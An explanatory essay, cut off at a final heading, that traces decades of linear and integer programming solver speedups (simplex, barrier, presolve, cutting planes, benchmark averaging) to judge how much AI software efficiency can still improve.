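# What decades of solver speedups suggest about the limits of AI software efficiency

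## What makes a program run faster: the chip, the code or the algorithm?

Software efficiency is the amount of useful computing that a program gets out of a given machine. It matters a great deal in artificial intelligence because developers train and run models on many thousands of chips, and making a program twice as fast is like having twice as much hardware. AI software is young, so its record of speedups is short. Solvers, which are programs that find the cheapest plan that obeys a list of constraints, such as an assignment of crews to planes, have a much longer record. People have written, sold and timed them since the 1950s, along with the linear algebra libraries they rely on, which are collections of ready-made routines for matrix arithmetic. These timings show how much faster software can get over decades, and how much of the speedup came from better machines.

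### The time identity

Any record of this kind mixes several sorts of progress. One identity separates them:

time = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization)

A new chip raises peak speed, which is the number of operations (additions and multiplications) per second that the chip could do if every arithmetic unit were always busy. Code tuning rearranges a program so that the same arithmetic keeps more of the chip busy. This raises utilization, the share of peak speed that the program achieves. A better algorithm needs fewer operations. These gains multiply, so a chip with four times the peak speed, code with twice the utilization and an algorithm with half the operations together make a program 16 times faster. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, an article on computing after the end of Moore's law (the long trend of ever smaller transistors), lists the same sources of future gains (software,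 algorithms and hardware) and predicts that the gains will be uneven and subject to diminishing returns.

In the MIT lecture *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Chen (2025) compares ten versions of a program that multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by the schoolbook method, which takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. The machine's peak speed is 836 billion operations per second, so the job takes at least 0.16 seconds. A plain Python program took 21,042 seconds, nearly six hours, at less than a thousandth of one percent of peak. The same loops in C took 1,156 seconds. Swapping the order of two loops, so that the program reads neighboring numbers from memory one after another, made it 6.5 times faster again. Later versions added better compiler settings, all 18 processor cores, smaller blocks that fit in the chip's fast cache memory, and hand-written instructions that process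 several numbers at once. The final version took 0.39 seconds, 53,292 times faster than Python. The operation count never changed, so the whole gain came from higher utilization, the share of peak speed achieved. Utilization ended at 41.7%, compared with 40.1% for Intel's professional library. Chen warns that matrix multiplication is an exception, and that most programs start from a better baseline and have less to gain.

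Programs do not automatically get all the extra speed of a new chip. Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, ran the 0.39-second version on a newer server with 5.5 times the peak speed, and it took about 0.12 seconds. The hardware speedup, meaning how much faster the same program runs on a newer machine, was only a little over 3, and utilization fell to about 25%. A version rewritten for the new chip's wider instructions took 0.052 seconds and reached 57.7% utilization. That last gain needed both the new hardware and the new code, which is one reason published splits between the two are rough. Algorithmic speedup, the gain on a fixed machine from a method that needs less work, is also hard to isolate because people usually measure it together with better code.

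### Why tuning runs out

Utilization cannot exceed 100%, because peak speed assumes that every unit is always busy. Tuning can therefore speed a program up by at most a factor of 1 divided by its utilization. The number of operations also has a minimum, since a method must at least write out its answer. For most problems, that minimum is far below what the best known method needs, and nobody knows how close a better method could come. Chen's matrix product, for example, has about 17 million entries, but the schoolbook method takes 137 billion operations to compute it.

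A job of 4 trillion operations takes 10 seconds on a chip that peaks at 1 trillion operations per second and runs at 40% utilization. Perfect tuning would cut this to 4 seconds, so tuning can speed up the job by at most 2.5 times. An algorithm that needs a tenth of the operations would take 1 second at the same utilization, a gain of 10 times. If the new algorithm suits the chip badly and utilization falls to 10%, the job takes 4 seconds, the same as the old algorithm with perfect tuning. At 4% utilization it takes 10 seconds, as long as the original. Forty percent is a realistic starting point, since Chen's best code runs near it and Meta has reported similar figures for training its Llama 3.1 language models.

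### The memory limit and Amdahl's law

Utilization often falls in this way because of memory. Arithmetic units can only work on numbers that have reached them, and main memory delivers numbers slowly. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, put the limit into one formula:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that main memory can supply. Operations per byte is the amount of arithmetic a program does for each byte it moves between main memory and the caches. For example, a server with AMD Opteron X2 chips has a peak speed of 17.6 billion operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 15 billion bytes per second. If a program does 2 operations per byte, memory can supply enough data for 30 billion operations per second. That is more than the chips can do, so the program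 is compute-bound, meaning that peak speed limits it. A program that does 0.25 operations per byte is memory-bound, because memory can supply only enough data for 3.75 billion operations per second, or 21% of peak.

Solvers are at that low end of operations per byte. They work mostly on sparse matrices, whose entries are almost all zeros that the program does not store. To multiply a sparse matrix by a vector, a program typically fetches an 8-byte number and its 4-byte column number for each stored entry, then does one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2 operations for 12 bytes, or 0.17 per byte, and Williams and colleagues give a range of 0.17 to 0.25 for this task. Dense matrices, whose entries are mostly nonzero, allow many more operations per byte because a program can reuse each block many times once it is in cache. The number of operations per byte rises as the matrix grows.

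So a low utilization figure is not enough to show that a program has room for tuning. A sparse program running at 20% of peak on the Opteron X2 has almost none. The next chip, the Opteron X4, does not help it either, because it had slightly more than four times the peak speed but the same memory bandwidth. Only programs above about 1 operation per byte could gain from it. For a program at 0.25, the attainable speed stayed at 3.75 billion operations per second and the best possible utilization dropped to about 5%. Careless code can fall well short of even these limits. On the X2, a program that did not use the chip's parallel instructions and did unequal numbers of additions and multiplications could reach only 2.2 billion operations per second, an eighth of peak.

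Programs also consist of parts, and an improvement usually reaches only some of them. Amdahl's law gives the consequence. If an improvement makes a fraction f of the running time S times faster, then

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/S)

If the tenfold better algorithm from the example above replaces a routine that takes 80% of a program's running time, the whole program speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Even an infinitely fast routine would yield only a fivefold speedup, because the other 20% remains. This limit is called Amdahl's law, after the IBM engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 against building computers from many processors. In *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, he observed that about 40% of executed instructions managed data and had to run in sequence. He thought a special-purpose machine might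 halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third, so parallel hardware could raise throughput five to seven times at most. Hill and Marty (2007), in *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*, point out that Amdahl gave no equation and that the formula came later. They also calculate that a program that is 99% parallel runs at most 91 times faster on 1,024 cores.

### Linear and integer programs

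Most of the solver record concerns two kinds of problem. One is the linear program (LP), which minimizes a linear cost under linear constraints. For example, suppose a haulier must move 11 tonnes. A large truck carries 5 tonnes and costs 40, and a small one carries 3 tonnes and costs 27. With x large trucks and y small ones, the LP is to minimize 40x + 27y, subject to 5x + 3y ≥ 11 and x, y ≥ 0. Large trucks cost less per tonne, so the answer is 2.2 large trucks at a cost of 88.

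A mixed-integer program (MIP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, which makes it much harder to solve. The truck problem becomes a MIP because nobody can send a fifth of a truck. Rounding up to three large trucks costs 120, but the best whole-number plan uses one large truck and two small ones, which carry exactly 11 tonnes for 94. Real problems have the same form but are much larger. *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019), a regularly updated set of slides, lists an LP with about 250 million variables.

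The standard method for a MIP is branch and bound. The solver first ignores the whole-number rule and solves the LP. It then picks a fractional variable and splits the problem in two, here into plans with at most two large trucks and plans with at least three. It solves an LP for each half, splits again where the answer is still fractional, and drops any branch that cannot beat the best plan so far. The haulier's problem takes seven LPs this way. A better algorithm solves it with one LP by adding an extra constraint, called a cutting plane. Two trucks carry at most 10 tonnes, so every whole-number plan uses at least three trucks. Adding x + y ≥ 3 to the first LP makes its answer one large truck and two small ones.

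Real solvers have gained in the same way. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, found the biggest speedups where newer solvers needed fewer nodes (subproblems in the search). On one test problem, the count fell from 28,354 nodes to one. The running time fell from more than 32 hours with an old solver on a Pentium III to under 3 seconds with a new solver on a modern chip, a speedup of 43,725 times. The newer chip accounts for a factor of about 20.

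### Averaging speedups

One outlier like that can dominate an average. Ordinary averages of speedups can also contradict themselves. Suppose solver A takes 1 second on one problem and 1,000 seconds on another, while solver B takes 10 and 100. B's speedups over A are 0.1 and 10, which average 5.05, so B looks about five times faster. A's speedups over B are 10 and 0.1, so A also looks about five times faster. The geometric mean, which multiplies N running times together and takes the Nth root, avoids the contradiction. It is 31.6 seconds for both solvers.

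It still treats a cut from 0.2 seconds to 0.01 as a twentyfold gain, though no user would notice. Commercial developers therefore use the shifted geometric mean, which adds a constant s to every time before multiplying and subtracts it at the end:

shifted geometric mean = ((t₁ + s) × (t₂ + s) × … × (t_N + s))^(1/N) − s

Mittelmann gives 10 seconds as the typical shift. Suppose an old solver takes 0.2 and 1,000 seconds on two problems, and a new one takes 0.01 and 500. The speedup is 6.3 by the plain geometric mean and 1.5 with a 10-second shift. The shifted figure is closer to the roughly twofold speedup that someone waiting for both answers would see.

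### Why solvers are a useful comparison for AI

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reviews the solver studies as earlier work on the same question. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) explains that solvers are useful to study because companies sold distinct releases, which researchers can compare on the same hardware. Koch and colleagues compared solvers from 2000 to 2003 with releases from 2017 to 2020 by running them all on the same computer.

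The test problems stay fixed as well. MIPLIB is a public library of MIPs, many of them from real applications. *MIPLIB 2010* reports that 35 of the 60 problems in the 2003 edition were open at the start, and only four were still open by the end of 2010. Companies also have a commercial reason to make solvers faster. Mittelmann calls optimization software "a cutthroat business", and *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists recent entrants from Cardinal Operations in 2019, Alibaba in 2020 and Huawei in 2021. Because several companies had good reason to look for easy speedups, a long stall in this field is stronger evidence that few remain than a stall in a field where nobody was trying.

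The same rivalry also distorts the measured speedups. Koch and colleagues think developers' tuning on the MIPLIB problems favors the newer solvers. The 2020 study of neural networks notes that the chief executive of Gurobi, a solver company, designed and ran the LP benchmark the study relies on, and had an incentive to show large gains. Old software can also become unusable. When Koch, Martin and Pfetsch (2016), in *Progress in Academic Computational Integer Programming*, looked into repeating published results from an academic solver of the 1990s, they still had its source code and even a similar computer. But the solver depended on version 5.0 of the commercial package CPLEX. Any license for that version had expired years before, and IBM, which by then owned CPLEX, was unwilling to release the code because of the legal effort involved.

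## How much did linear programming gain from algorithms, and how much from machines?

Between 1988 and 2004, solving a large linear program became about 5.3 million times faster. Better software contributed a factor of about 3,300, and faster machines about 1,600. Both numbers come from Robert Bixby, who co-founded the company behind CPLEX in 1988 and later co-founded Gurobi, so he was timing his own product. Many people quote these numbers, often incorrectly.

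### Forty years of the simplex method

The record starts with a calculation by hand. George Dantzig invented the simplex method in 1947 while working for the US Air Force. The method moves from corner to corner of the set of allowed plans and stops when no neighboring corner is better. An early user named Laderman tried it on the diet problem, which asks for the cheapest mix of foods that meets a person's daily needs. *Solving Linear and Integer Programs* (Grötschel, 2014) reports that ten people with desk calculators spent 120 person-days on the calculation, which covered 77 foods and 9 nutrients. They found a diet costing $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than the economist George Stigler had estimated without the method.

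*Linear Programming* (Bixby, 2022) dates the first computer code for linear programming to 1951. It ran on the SEAC, a machine at the US National Bureau of Standards, and took 18 hours and 73 steps to solve a problem with 48 equations and 71 variables, or about 15 minutes a step. A group at the RAND Corporation then tried a card-fed calculator. The group's first program computed the full inverse of a matrix at every step, and the result appalled Dantzig, according to *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012). When the group instead stored the inverse as a chain of simple factors, the same device solved a diet problem with 26 constraints in about eight hours, much of it spent feeding in cards. Even in 1953, the linear algebra inside each step determined whether the method was usable.

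Capacity grew quickly after that, from 101 constraints on an IBM 701 in the mid-1950s to 1,024 on an IBM 7090 in the early 1960s and 32,000 in the early 1970s. By the mid-1980s most people in the field thought LP software had gone about as far as it could, despite some published evidence to the contrary. A 1986 comparison found that LINDO, the best LP code for personal computers, was 166 times slower than IBM's mainframe package. Bixby estimates that the mainframe was only about 15 times faster than the PC, which leaves a factor of about 11 between two programs built on the same basic method.

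### The 3,300 and the 1,600

Bixby published the main study in *Operations Research* in 2002 and updated it in 2004. It starts with the primal simplex code of 1988 (primal simplex is Dantzig's original form of the method) and ends with the version of CPLEX then current. Its software factor compares old and new methods on equal hardware, so Bixby calls it machine-independent. Its machine factor compares workstations of the late 1980s with later PCs. Bixby and Rothberg explain the testing in *Solving Linear and Integer Programs* (2003). For the biggest test, they collected 680 LPs from real applications. The 82 models they list have between 16,223 and 10.8 million constraints. They ran two methods on every model, with a limit of four days per LP, divided one solution time by the other, and took the geometric mean of the ratios.

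In 2002 the two factors stood at 2,360 and 800, or about 1.9 million together. The 2004 update raised them to 3,300 and 1,600, or 5.28 million. (The table in Bixby's 2012 chapter misprints the second factor as 2,000 in one row.) Spread over 16 years, they imply yearly gains of

3,300^(1/16) ≈ 1.66 from software and 1,600^(1/16) ≈ 1.59 from machines

At those rates, software doubled LP speed about every 16 months and hardware about every 18. Between the two versions of the study, the speedup from software rose only 1.4-fold while the speedup from machines doubled. After 2004, software gains nearly stopped for a decade.

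The 3,300 figure depends on a choice that Bixby admits is debatable. For each model, the study takes the fastest of three algorithms (primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier) and compares it with primal simplex in 1988. A user doesn't know in advance which of the three will be fastest. Bixby and Rothberg put the best of three at 7.5 times faster than the primal simplex of 2003, and the dual simplex at 2.6 times faster. If those ratios carry over to the 2002 figure of 2,360, software made solving about 315 times faster for a user who stayed with primal simplex throughout, and about 820 times faster for one who switched to dual simplex for everything. The 820 is almost exactly the hardware factor for the same years. A user with three processors could run all three algorithms at once and stop at the first answer, but that takes three times the hardware.

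No single test could cover more than ten years, so Bixby multiplied the average speedups from several tests to get the 3,300-fold figure. He did not measure it directly on a fixed set of models. Measured speedups also depend on the choice of test models. Koch and colleagues point out that people tend to collect difficult problems for testing, but under-represent the kinds of model that the solvers of the day cannot handle well.

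### What happens in a pivot

A small example from Bixby and Rothberg's slides shows how the simplex method works. Maximize 3a + 2b + 2c, subject to a + c ≤ 8, a + b ≤ 7 and a + 2b ≤ 12, with no variable below zero. The method starts at the corner where all three variables are zero. Raising a adds the most, 3 per unit, until the second constraint stops it at 7. This gives (7, 0, 0), with a total of 21. Raising c adds 2 per unit until the first constraint stops it at 1, which gives (7, 0, 1) and a total of 23. Each unit of b then forces a down by one, which lets c rise by one, for a net gain of 2 − 3 + 2 = 1. The third constraint allows five such units, so the method reaches (2, 5, 6), with a total of 28. It stops there because no further move increases the total.

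Each of these moves is a pivot. On a large LP, the solver first picks a variable to raise, a step called pricing. It then solves a linear system to learn how the rest of the plan changes as that variable grows, and checks which constraint stops it. A second linear system and a multiplication by the constraint matrix update the rates of gain for the next pivot. Hall and McKinnon (2002), in *Hyper-sparsity in the revised simplex method and how to exploit it*, give the same count of two linear systems and one matrix-vector product per iteration. Each system has as many rows as the LP has constraints. So

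solution time = number of pivots × time per pivot

and a developer can work on either factor.

### Fewer pivots: the dual simplex method and LAU2

Every LP has a dual, a second LP with the same optimal value. The haulier from the previous section minimized 40x + 27y subject to 5x + 3y ≥ 11. The dual asks for the highest price p per tonne at which neither truck earns more than it costs: maximize 11p subject to 5p ≤ 40 and 3p ≤ 27. The answer is p = 8, which gives 88, the same as the minimum cost in the original problem. Primal simplex keeps the plan workable throughout and lowers its cost. Dual simplex keeps the prices within the dual's constraints while it repairs the plan until it satisfies all the original ones.

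This helps a lot when someone changes a problem after solving it. If the haulier adds the cutting plane x + y ≥ 3, the old answer of 2.2 large trucks violates it, but the prices are still consistent. Dual simplex can start from that answer and reach one large truck and two small ones in a single pivot. For decades, developers used it almost only for this kind of re-solving, inside branch and bound. It became a general-purpose algorithm because of one airline model that was hard to solve.

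LAU2, a linear program for assigning aircraft types to flights, had 4,420 constraints and 6,711 variables. An airline had promised to buy computers from the supercomputer maker Cray if Cray could get it solved. Bixby recounts that in 1987 CPLEX ran for seven hours on a Cray without finding a plan that met all the constraints. The trouble was degeneracy, where so many constraints meet at one corner that the simplex method can pivot repeatedly without leaving it. After some repairs CPLEX could solve LAU2, but slowly. John Gregory of Cray then reported that a barrier code had solved it in 1,200 seconds, and recommended giving up on simplex.

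Bixby instead guessed that the dual might be less degenerate, and wrote a dual simplex code. With Dantzig's pricing rule, which picks the variable with the largest gain per unit, the code solved LAU2 in 2,440 seconds on a Hewlett-Packard workstation. Primal simplex took 27,765 seconds on the same machine, about 11 times as long. Steepest-edge pricing then cut the dual time to 273 seconds, a further factor of 9. The gain per unit in Dantzig's rule depends on the units, so a variable counted in grams looks worse than the same variable counted in tonnes. Steepest edge instead measures the gain per distance traveled. Keeping track of those distances makes each pivot slower, but the method needs far fewer pivots.

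Dual simplex is not always the fastest method. Bixby also gives times for an American Airlines crew-scheduling model with very few constraints and very many variables. The two models ran on different machines and versions, so only times within a column are comparable.

| Method | LAU2 (4,420 constraints, 6,711 variables) | Crew scheduling (837 constraints, 1.3 million variables) |
|---|---|---|
| Primal simplex | 27,765 s | 93.1 s |
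| Dual simplex | 273 s | 416.0 s |
| Barrier | 1,400 s | 25.9 s |
| Sifting | not given | 11.9 s |

Sifting solves an LP faster by doing less arithmetic. It starts with a small subset of the variables, solves that smaller LP, uses the resulting prices to find left-out variables that would lower the cost, adds them and repeats. In 1989 Bixby and four colleagues used it to solve the full crew model, which had 12.75 million variables, in 247 seconds on a Cray. The LP never had more than 45,083 variables at once.

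Dual simplex was 100 times faster than primal simplex on one of these models and more than four times slower on the other. Differences this large are the reason for the best-of-three rule. Bixby later found in *Solving Linear and Integer Programs* that dual simplex was only 1.06 times faster than barrier on average on models with at least 50,000 constraints.

### Through the inside: the barrier method

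The barrier method searches through the inside of the allowed region instead of following its corners. It adds a penalty to the objective that grows without limit near any constraint, then gradually shrinks the penalty so that the search approaches the best answer. This takes few iterations. In the 1989 crew-scheduling runs, the barrier code took between 9 and 33 iterations on LPs with 1,688 to 45,083 variables. But each iteration solves a large linear system, and nearly all of the computation goes into factoring that system's matrix into two triangular ones.

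The amount of arithmetic in a factorization depends on the order in which the solver eliminates the unknowns. Suppose 1,000 unknowns form a star, where one central unknown shares an equation with each of the others and there are no other connections. If the solver eliminates the center first, every pair of the remaining unknowns becomes linked, and the triangular factor holds about 500,000 numbers. If it eliminates the center last, the factor holds 1,999. The answer is the same, but the arithmetic drops from hundreds of millions of operations to a few thousand. Real matrices are less extreme, but a good order still saves a lot of arithmetic.

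A 1990s collaboration between CPLEX and the computer maker SGI is one of the few cases where someone recorded the parts of a speedup separately. Their new barrier solver was about 40 times faster than OSL, the rival IBM package that airlines used. Bixby attributed a factor of 3 to 4 to newer SGI hardware, 4 to 5 to spreading the work over eight processors, and 3 to 4 to a better elimination order. Only the better elimination order reduced the amount of arithmetic. The gain from spreading the work could equally be counted as software or hardware, because the solver made more use of a machine that had more processors. When American Airlines and US Air were considering a merger and needed to evaluate a combined fleet quickly, OSL took three to four hours and the new solver took five minutes.

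Integer programming needs an answer at a corner, which the barrier method generally doesn't provide. Commercial solvers therefore finish with a step called crossover, which is essentially a simplex computation. Nobody had much success running simplex on many processors, and Bixby reported in 2012 that crossover was taking a growing share of the total time, as Amdahl's law predicts.

### Cheaper pivots: sparse linear algebra and presolve

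Bixby lists four main advances from around 1990: the general-purpose dual simplex method, steepest-edge pricing, better matrix factorization for barrier methods, and "vastly improved linear algebra" for simplex on large, sparse models.

A simplex code can save time by skipping zeros. Suppose an LP has 400,000 constraints and the solution of one of the linear systems in a pivot has 50 nonzero entries. A code that checks all 400,000 positions wastes almost all of its time. A better code uses the pattern of the matrix to work out where nonzeros can appear, and visits only those positions. Hall and McKinnon call this scarcity of nonzeros hyper-sparsity. The 2000 version of *Hyper-sparsity in the revised simplex method* reports that exploiting it made their solver 5.61 times faster on average over the test problems that had the property, with no change to the simplex method itself.

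Presolve shrinks the model before the first pivot. If the haulier's model also contained the constraint 5x + 3y ≥ 9, presolve would delete it, because any plan that carries 11 tonnes already satisfies it. Real models, which programs often generate, contain many such rows, along with variables that can take only one value. Each deleted row makes the linear systems in every later pivot smaller. Whizard, an LP code from about 1980, had one of the first really successful versions of presolve.

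### The model behind the figure of 43,000

In a well-known comparison on a single production planning model, the early 2003 version of CPLEX was about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version on the same machine, a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4. The model has 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. Bixby started the 1988 version on 13 November 2002, and it took 29.8 days to finish. The 1997 version took 1.5 hours, the 2002 version took 86.7 seconds and the early 2003 version took 59.1 seconds.

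The Berlin mathematician Martin Grötschel passed the example on, and in 2010 the US president's science advisers used it in *Designing a Digital Future*, a report on federal computing research. A blog post by Cook reproduces the passage, which puts the model's solution time at 82 years in 1988 and about one minute in 2003. That is a 43-million-fold improvement, with a factor of 1,000 from processors and 43,000 from algorithms. The 82 years must be an estimate, and it matches 29.8 days multiplied by the factor of 1,000 for processors. UW CSE's *Software Progress Beats Moore’s Law* (2011) quotes Ed Lazowska, who co-chaired the working group behind the report, saying that algorithms make even the exponential gains of Moore's law "look trivial".

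Bixby's average doesn't support that. It shows software getting 1.66 times faster each year over 16 years and hardware 1.59 times faster, and a good part of the software lead depends on the best-of-three rule. The planning model gained 13 times as much as the average because its baseline was very slow. Bixby ran a 1988 code on a problem it was never meant for, with about 90 times as many constraints as LAU2, which that generation of software could not solve.

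Choosing a different test can also make the gain much smaller. ZIB's *Real Time Applications* (2009), slides from the Zuse Institute in Berlin, describes a meat company that re-solves an LP with 241,321 constraints each time a customer asks about an order. Allowing for machine speed, the 1988 version of CPLEX took 4.4 seconds and the 2004 version took 0.7, a gain of about six. Each solve starts from the previous answer, which is already nearly right, so there are few pivots to save.

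The 43,000-fold speedup is good evidence that software alone can gain four orders of magnitude on a fixed chip for some large problem, but poor evidence of what a typical user gained. The average of 3,300 is much better evidence of that, with the reservations above. Neither figure supports the claim in Gurobi's blog post *Mathematical Optimization Past Present and Future (Part 2)*, which credits LP algorithms with the whole five-million-fold speedup, even though that includes gains from hardware.

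Most retellings of the planning model leave out which algorithm produced the 59.1 seconds. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) identifies it as Dantzig's primal simplex method, from 1947. The improvements in algorithms that the advisers described were, in this case, better pricing, presolve and sparse linear algebra around that method. Cook also traces many of the gains in optimization to linear algebra. One commenter under the post objects that this is mostly true of interior-point methods, but the primal simplex result and Hall and McKinnon's factor of 5.61 both count against the objection.

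Keeping the chip busier is unlikely to explain the whole 43,500-fold gain. Suppose the 2003 code managed 20% of peak, about the memory limit for sparse work on the Opteron X2. If both codes did the same arithmetic, the 1988 code would have run at 0.0005% of peak, or about one useful operation for every 200,000 the chip could have done. Scanning long vectors of zeros can push utilization very low, and nobody published operation counts for the two runs, so the exact split can't be calculated. But most of a gain that large almost certainly came from taking fewer pivots and doing less arithmetic in each one.

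## How much did integer programming gain, and why do the published figures differ so much?

Software for linear programs gained little in the decade after 2004, but software for mixed-integer programs (MIPs) kept improving. Bixby puts the MIP gain between 1991 and 2017 at more than 1.3 million times on equal hardware. Koch and colleagues measured a gain of about 50 times between 2001 and 2020. Andrea Lodi, an integer programming researcher in Bologna, found a gain of 68 times between 1991 and 2007, while Bixby reports a gain of 29,530 times for the same two solver versions. All three researchers' figures come from timing real solvers on real problems. The figures differ mainly because the researchers used different methods to count problems that an old solver never finished.

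### Why the number of nodes matters most

A MIP solver works through a tree of LPs, one at each node, so

solution time = number of nodes × time per node

Each level of branching can double the number of nodes, so a full tree 30 levels deep has about 2 billion. A chip that solves every LP 1,000 times faster can search only about ten levels deeper in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A mathematical improvement that makes ten levels unnecessary gives about the same speedup, and sometimes such an improvement removes nearly the whole tree.

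In Bixby's example, a supply-chain model, the 1997 version of CPLEX needed 489,870 nodes and 3,466 seconds. The 2007 version needed 12 nodes and 0.63 seconds. Time per node rose about sevenfold, from 7 to 52 milliseconds, partly because the newer version generated 215 cutting planes. Bixby doesn't name the machines, but the node count doesn't depend on their speed.

Cutting planes are one way to avoid branching, and a single cut reduced the number of LPs needed for the haulier's problem from seven to one. Solvers add only the cuts that the current LP answer violates, so they never have to write out every possible cut. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) mentions solvers that prove an answer optimal for a system with more than 2^100,000 constraints.

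A heuristic, which is a quick search for a good plan without any proof, also saves branching. The haulier has 11 tonnes to move, and the LP answer is 2.2 large trucks (5 tonnes each, cost 40) at a cost of 88. Rounding down to two large trucks and adding a small one (3 tonnes, cost 27) gives a plan that costs 107. Swapping one of the large trucks for a small one gives the plan that costs 94. The solver now needs to consider only plans that cost 93 or less. At the LP's price of 8 per tonne, a large truck costs exactly what its load is worth and a small truck costs 3 more than its load is worth. So every plan costs

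88 + 3 × (small trucks) + 8 × (spare tonnes)

A plan costing 93 or less would have no spare tonnes and at most one small truck. The large trucks would then have to carry exactly 11 or 8 tonnes, which is impossible because neither is a multiple of 5. So 94 is the lowest possible cost, and the solver has proved it after solving one LP.

Presolve can tighten a model as well as shrink it. Suppose a depot can serve three customers, and the modeler writes one constraint requiring the number of customers served to be at most 3 × open, where open is 0 or 1. The LP can set open to one third, serve one customer and pay only a third of the depot's fixed cost. Presolve replaces the constraint with three, each requiring one customer's share of service to be at most open. Serving even one customer in full now requires paying the whole fixed cost. The model has more constraints, but its LP costs are much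 closer to the true cost, so the solver can drop branches sooner.

Some problems can't be solved without presolve, however fast the chip. Bixby describes a small customer model with 44 constraints and 51 variables. Branch and bound ran for 1.4 days and 32 million nodes without improving either its best plan or its bound. The cause was a pattern like the one in this problem: maximize x + y subject to 2x + 2y ≤ 1, where x and y can be any whole numbers, positive or negative. The LP answer is 0.5. However often the solver branches, some branch still allows 0.5, for example with x = −0.5 and y = 1, so the search never ends. Presolve divides the constraint by 2 and, because a sum of whole numbers is whole, rounds the right side down to get x + y ≤ 0, which solves the problem.

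Some problems became much faster to solve even though the search tree did not shrink. On the airline model air05, Koch and colleagues found that the node count rose slightly, from 1,961 to 2,189, while the time fell from 440 seconds on an old solver and chip to 2.1 seconds on new ones. The newer chip accounts for a factor of about 20, and most of the remaining factor of 10 probably came from solving the linear programs faster and from using several cores.

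### The backlog of 1998

Most of the ideas for shrinking the tree were old. Dantzig and two colleagues used LP and cutting planes to solve a 42-city traveling salesman problem in 1954, and Ralph Gomory published a general cutting-plane method a few years later. The commercial MIP codes of the early 1970s, such as IBM's MPSX/370, relied on branch and bound with simple heuristics. Bixby writes that their basic methods stayed largely unchanged until the late 1990s. Until then, the codes got faster only through faster machines and LP algorithms.

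Researchers had shown that commercial codes could solve harder problems. In 1983, Crowder, Johnson and Padberg added cuts and presolve to MPSX/370 and solved real problems that had looked intractable. Van Roy and Wolsey did the same with another commercial code, SCICONIC, in 1987. Neither result changed what companies sold. Bixby attributes this to the success of the 1970s codes, which were good enough to dominate the market. There was also doubt about the mathematics, since many people thought Gomory's cuts were useless in practice until Egon Balas and colleagues revived them in the 1990s.

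In 1998 the CPLEX developers tried to put as many of these ideas as possible into version 6.5. Bixby counts about thirty years of theory behind the release, virtually none of which had previously reached commercial codes. Version 6.5 was more than ten times faster than version 6.0 on the same machine, the largest jump in the CPLEX record. The next largest, a factor of nearly 5.5 in 1994, came from the maturing dual simplex method. According to *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, Bixby and Rothberg later switched off one type of cut at a time and found that removing Gomory's mixed-integer cut, the oldest, hurt performance most.

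Commercial developers competed on speed, yet for years their products lacked published ideas that offered a tenfold gain, even though academics had already tested those ideas inside the commercial codes. This weakens the argument that a long stall in a competitive field means few gains remain.

### How the same solvers gained 29,530 times and 68 times

Bixby ran the main test in late 2007. He recompiled twelve releases of CPLEX, from version 1.2 (1991) to version 11, and ran them on identical machines. The test set had 1,892 real-world models according to his 2012 account, or 1,852 according to his later slides. Each run had a limit of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. For each pair of consecutive releases, he kept the models that at least one of the two had solved. He divided the older release's time on each model by the newer release's, counting a failed run as 30,000 seconds,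 and took the geometric mean of these ratios. Multiplying the eleven means gave a total speedup of 29,530 times, or about 2.5 times per release.

Bixby then moved to Gurobi, whose first version, in 2009, was about as fast as CPLEX 11. His slides put the gains of the next six major releases at 2.2, 1.9, 1.3, 1.7, 1.9 and 2.5 times, or 43.2 in all. Multiplying that by the 29,530 for CPLEX gives about 1.28 million, slightly less than the "over 1.3 million" on the slides. The combined gain works out at about 1.8 times a year. The figures differ even within one company. In 2012 Bixby put the gain from Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 at 16.2 times, but the later slides put it at 9.3, probably because the test library had changed.

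Koch and colleagues report that Lodi compared the first and last of the CPLEX versions directly on 1,734 MIPs and found a geometric mean speedup of 67.9. A small example shows how the two methods can give different speedups. Suppose the time limit is 10,000 seconds and three versions of a solver each try two problems, A and B.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 1,000 s | 10 s | 10 s |
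| Problem B | not solved | not solved | 100 s |

Compared directly, version 3 is 100 times faster than version 1 on A, and also on B if the failed run counts as 10,000 seconds, so the average gain is 100. Bixby's method instead compares each version with the next and multiplies the gains. From version 1 to version 2, only A counts, because neither version solved B, and the gain is 100. From version 2 to version 3, A runs no faster and B runs 100 times faster, so the geometric mean is 10. The product is 1,000, ten times the gain measured directly on either problem.

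The product assumes that B would have gained as much from version 2 as A did, which nobody measured. The direct comparison can instead understate the gain, because version 1 might have needed a year for B, and the limit counts that year as 10,000 seconds. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* makes the same point about Bixby's test, where the limit applied mostly to the older solvers and made them look faster than they were.

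The real figures fit this explanation. If problems that neither version solved had stayed in the average at every step with a ratio of 1, the product of the steps would have equaled the direct comparison. The logarithm of the direct comparison, 67.9, is 41% of the logarithm of the product, 29,530, which suggests that on average about 41% of the problems were counted at each step. CPLEX 1.2 solved 15.0% of the 1,852 models within the limit and CPLEX 11 solved 67.1%, and the midpoint is 41%. The test sets were not identical, so this is only a rough check, but dropping the unsolved problems seems to account for nearly the whole gap.

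### The best solvers of 2001 and 2020

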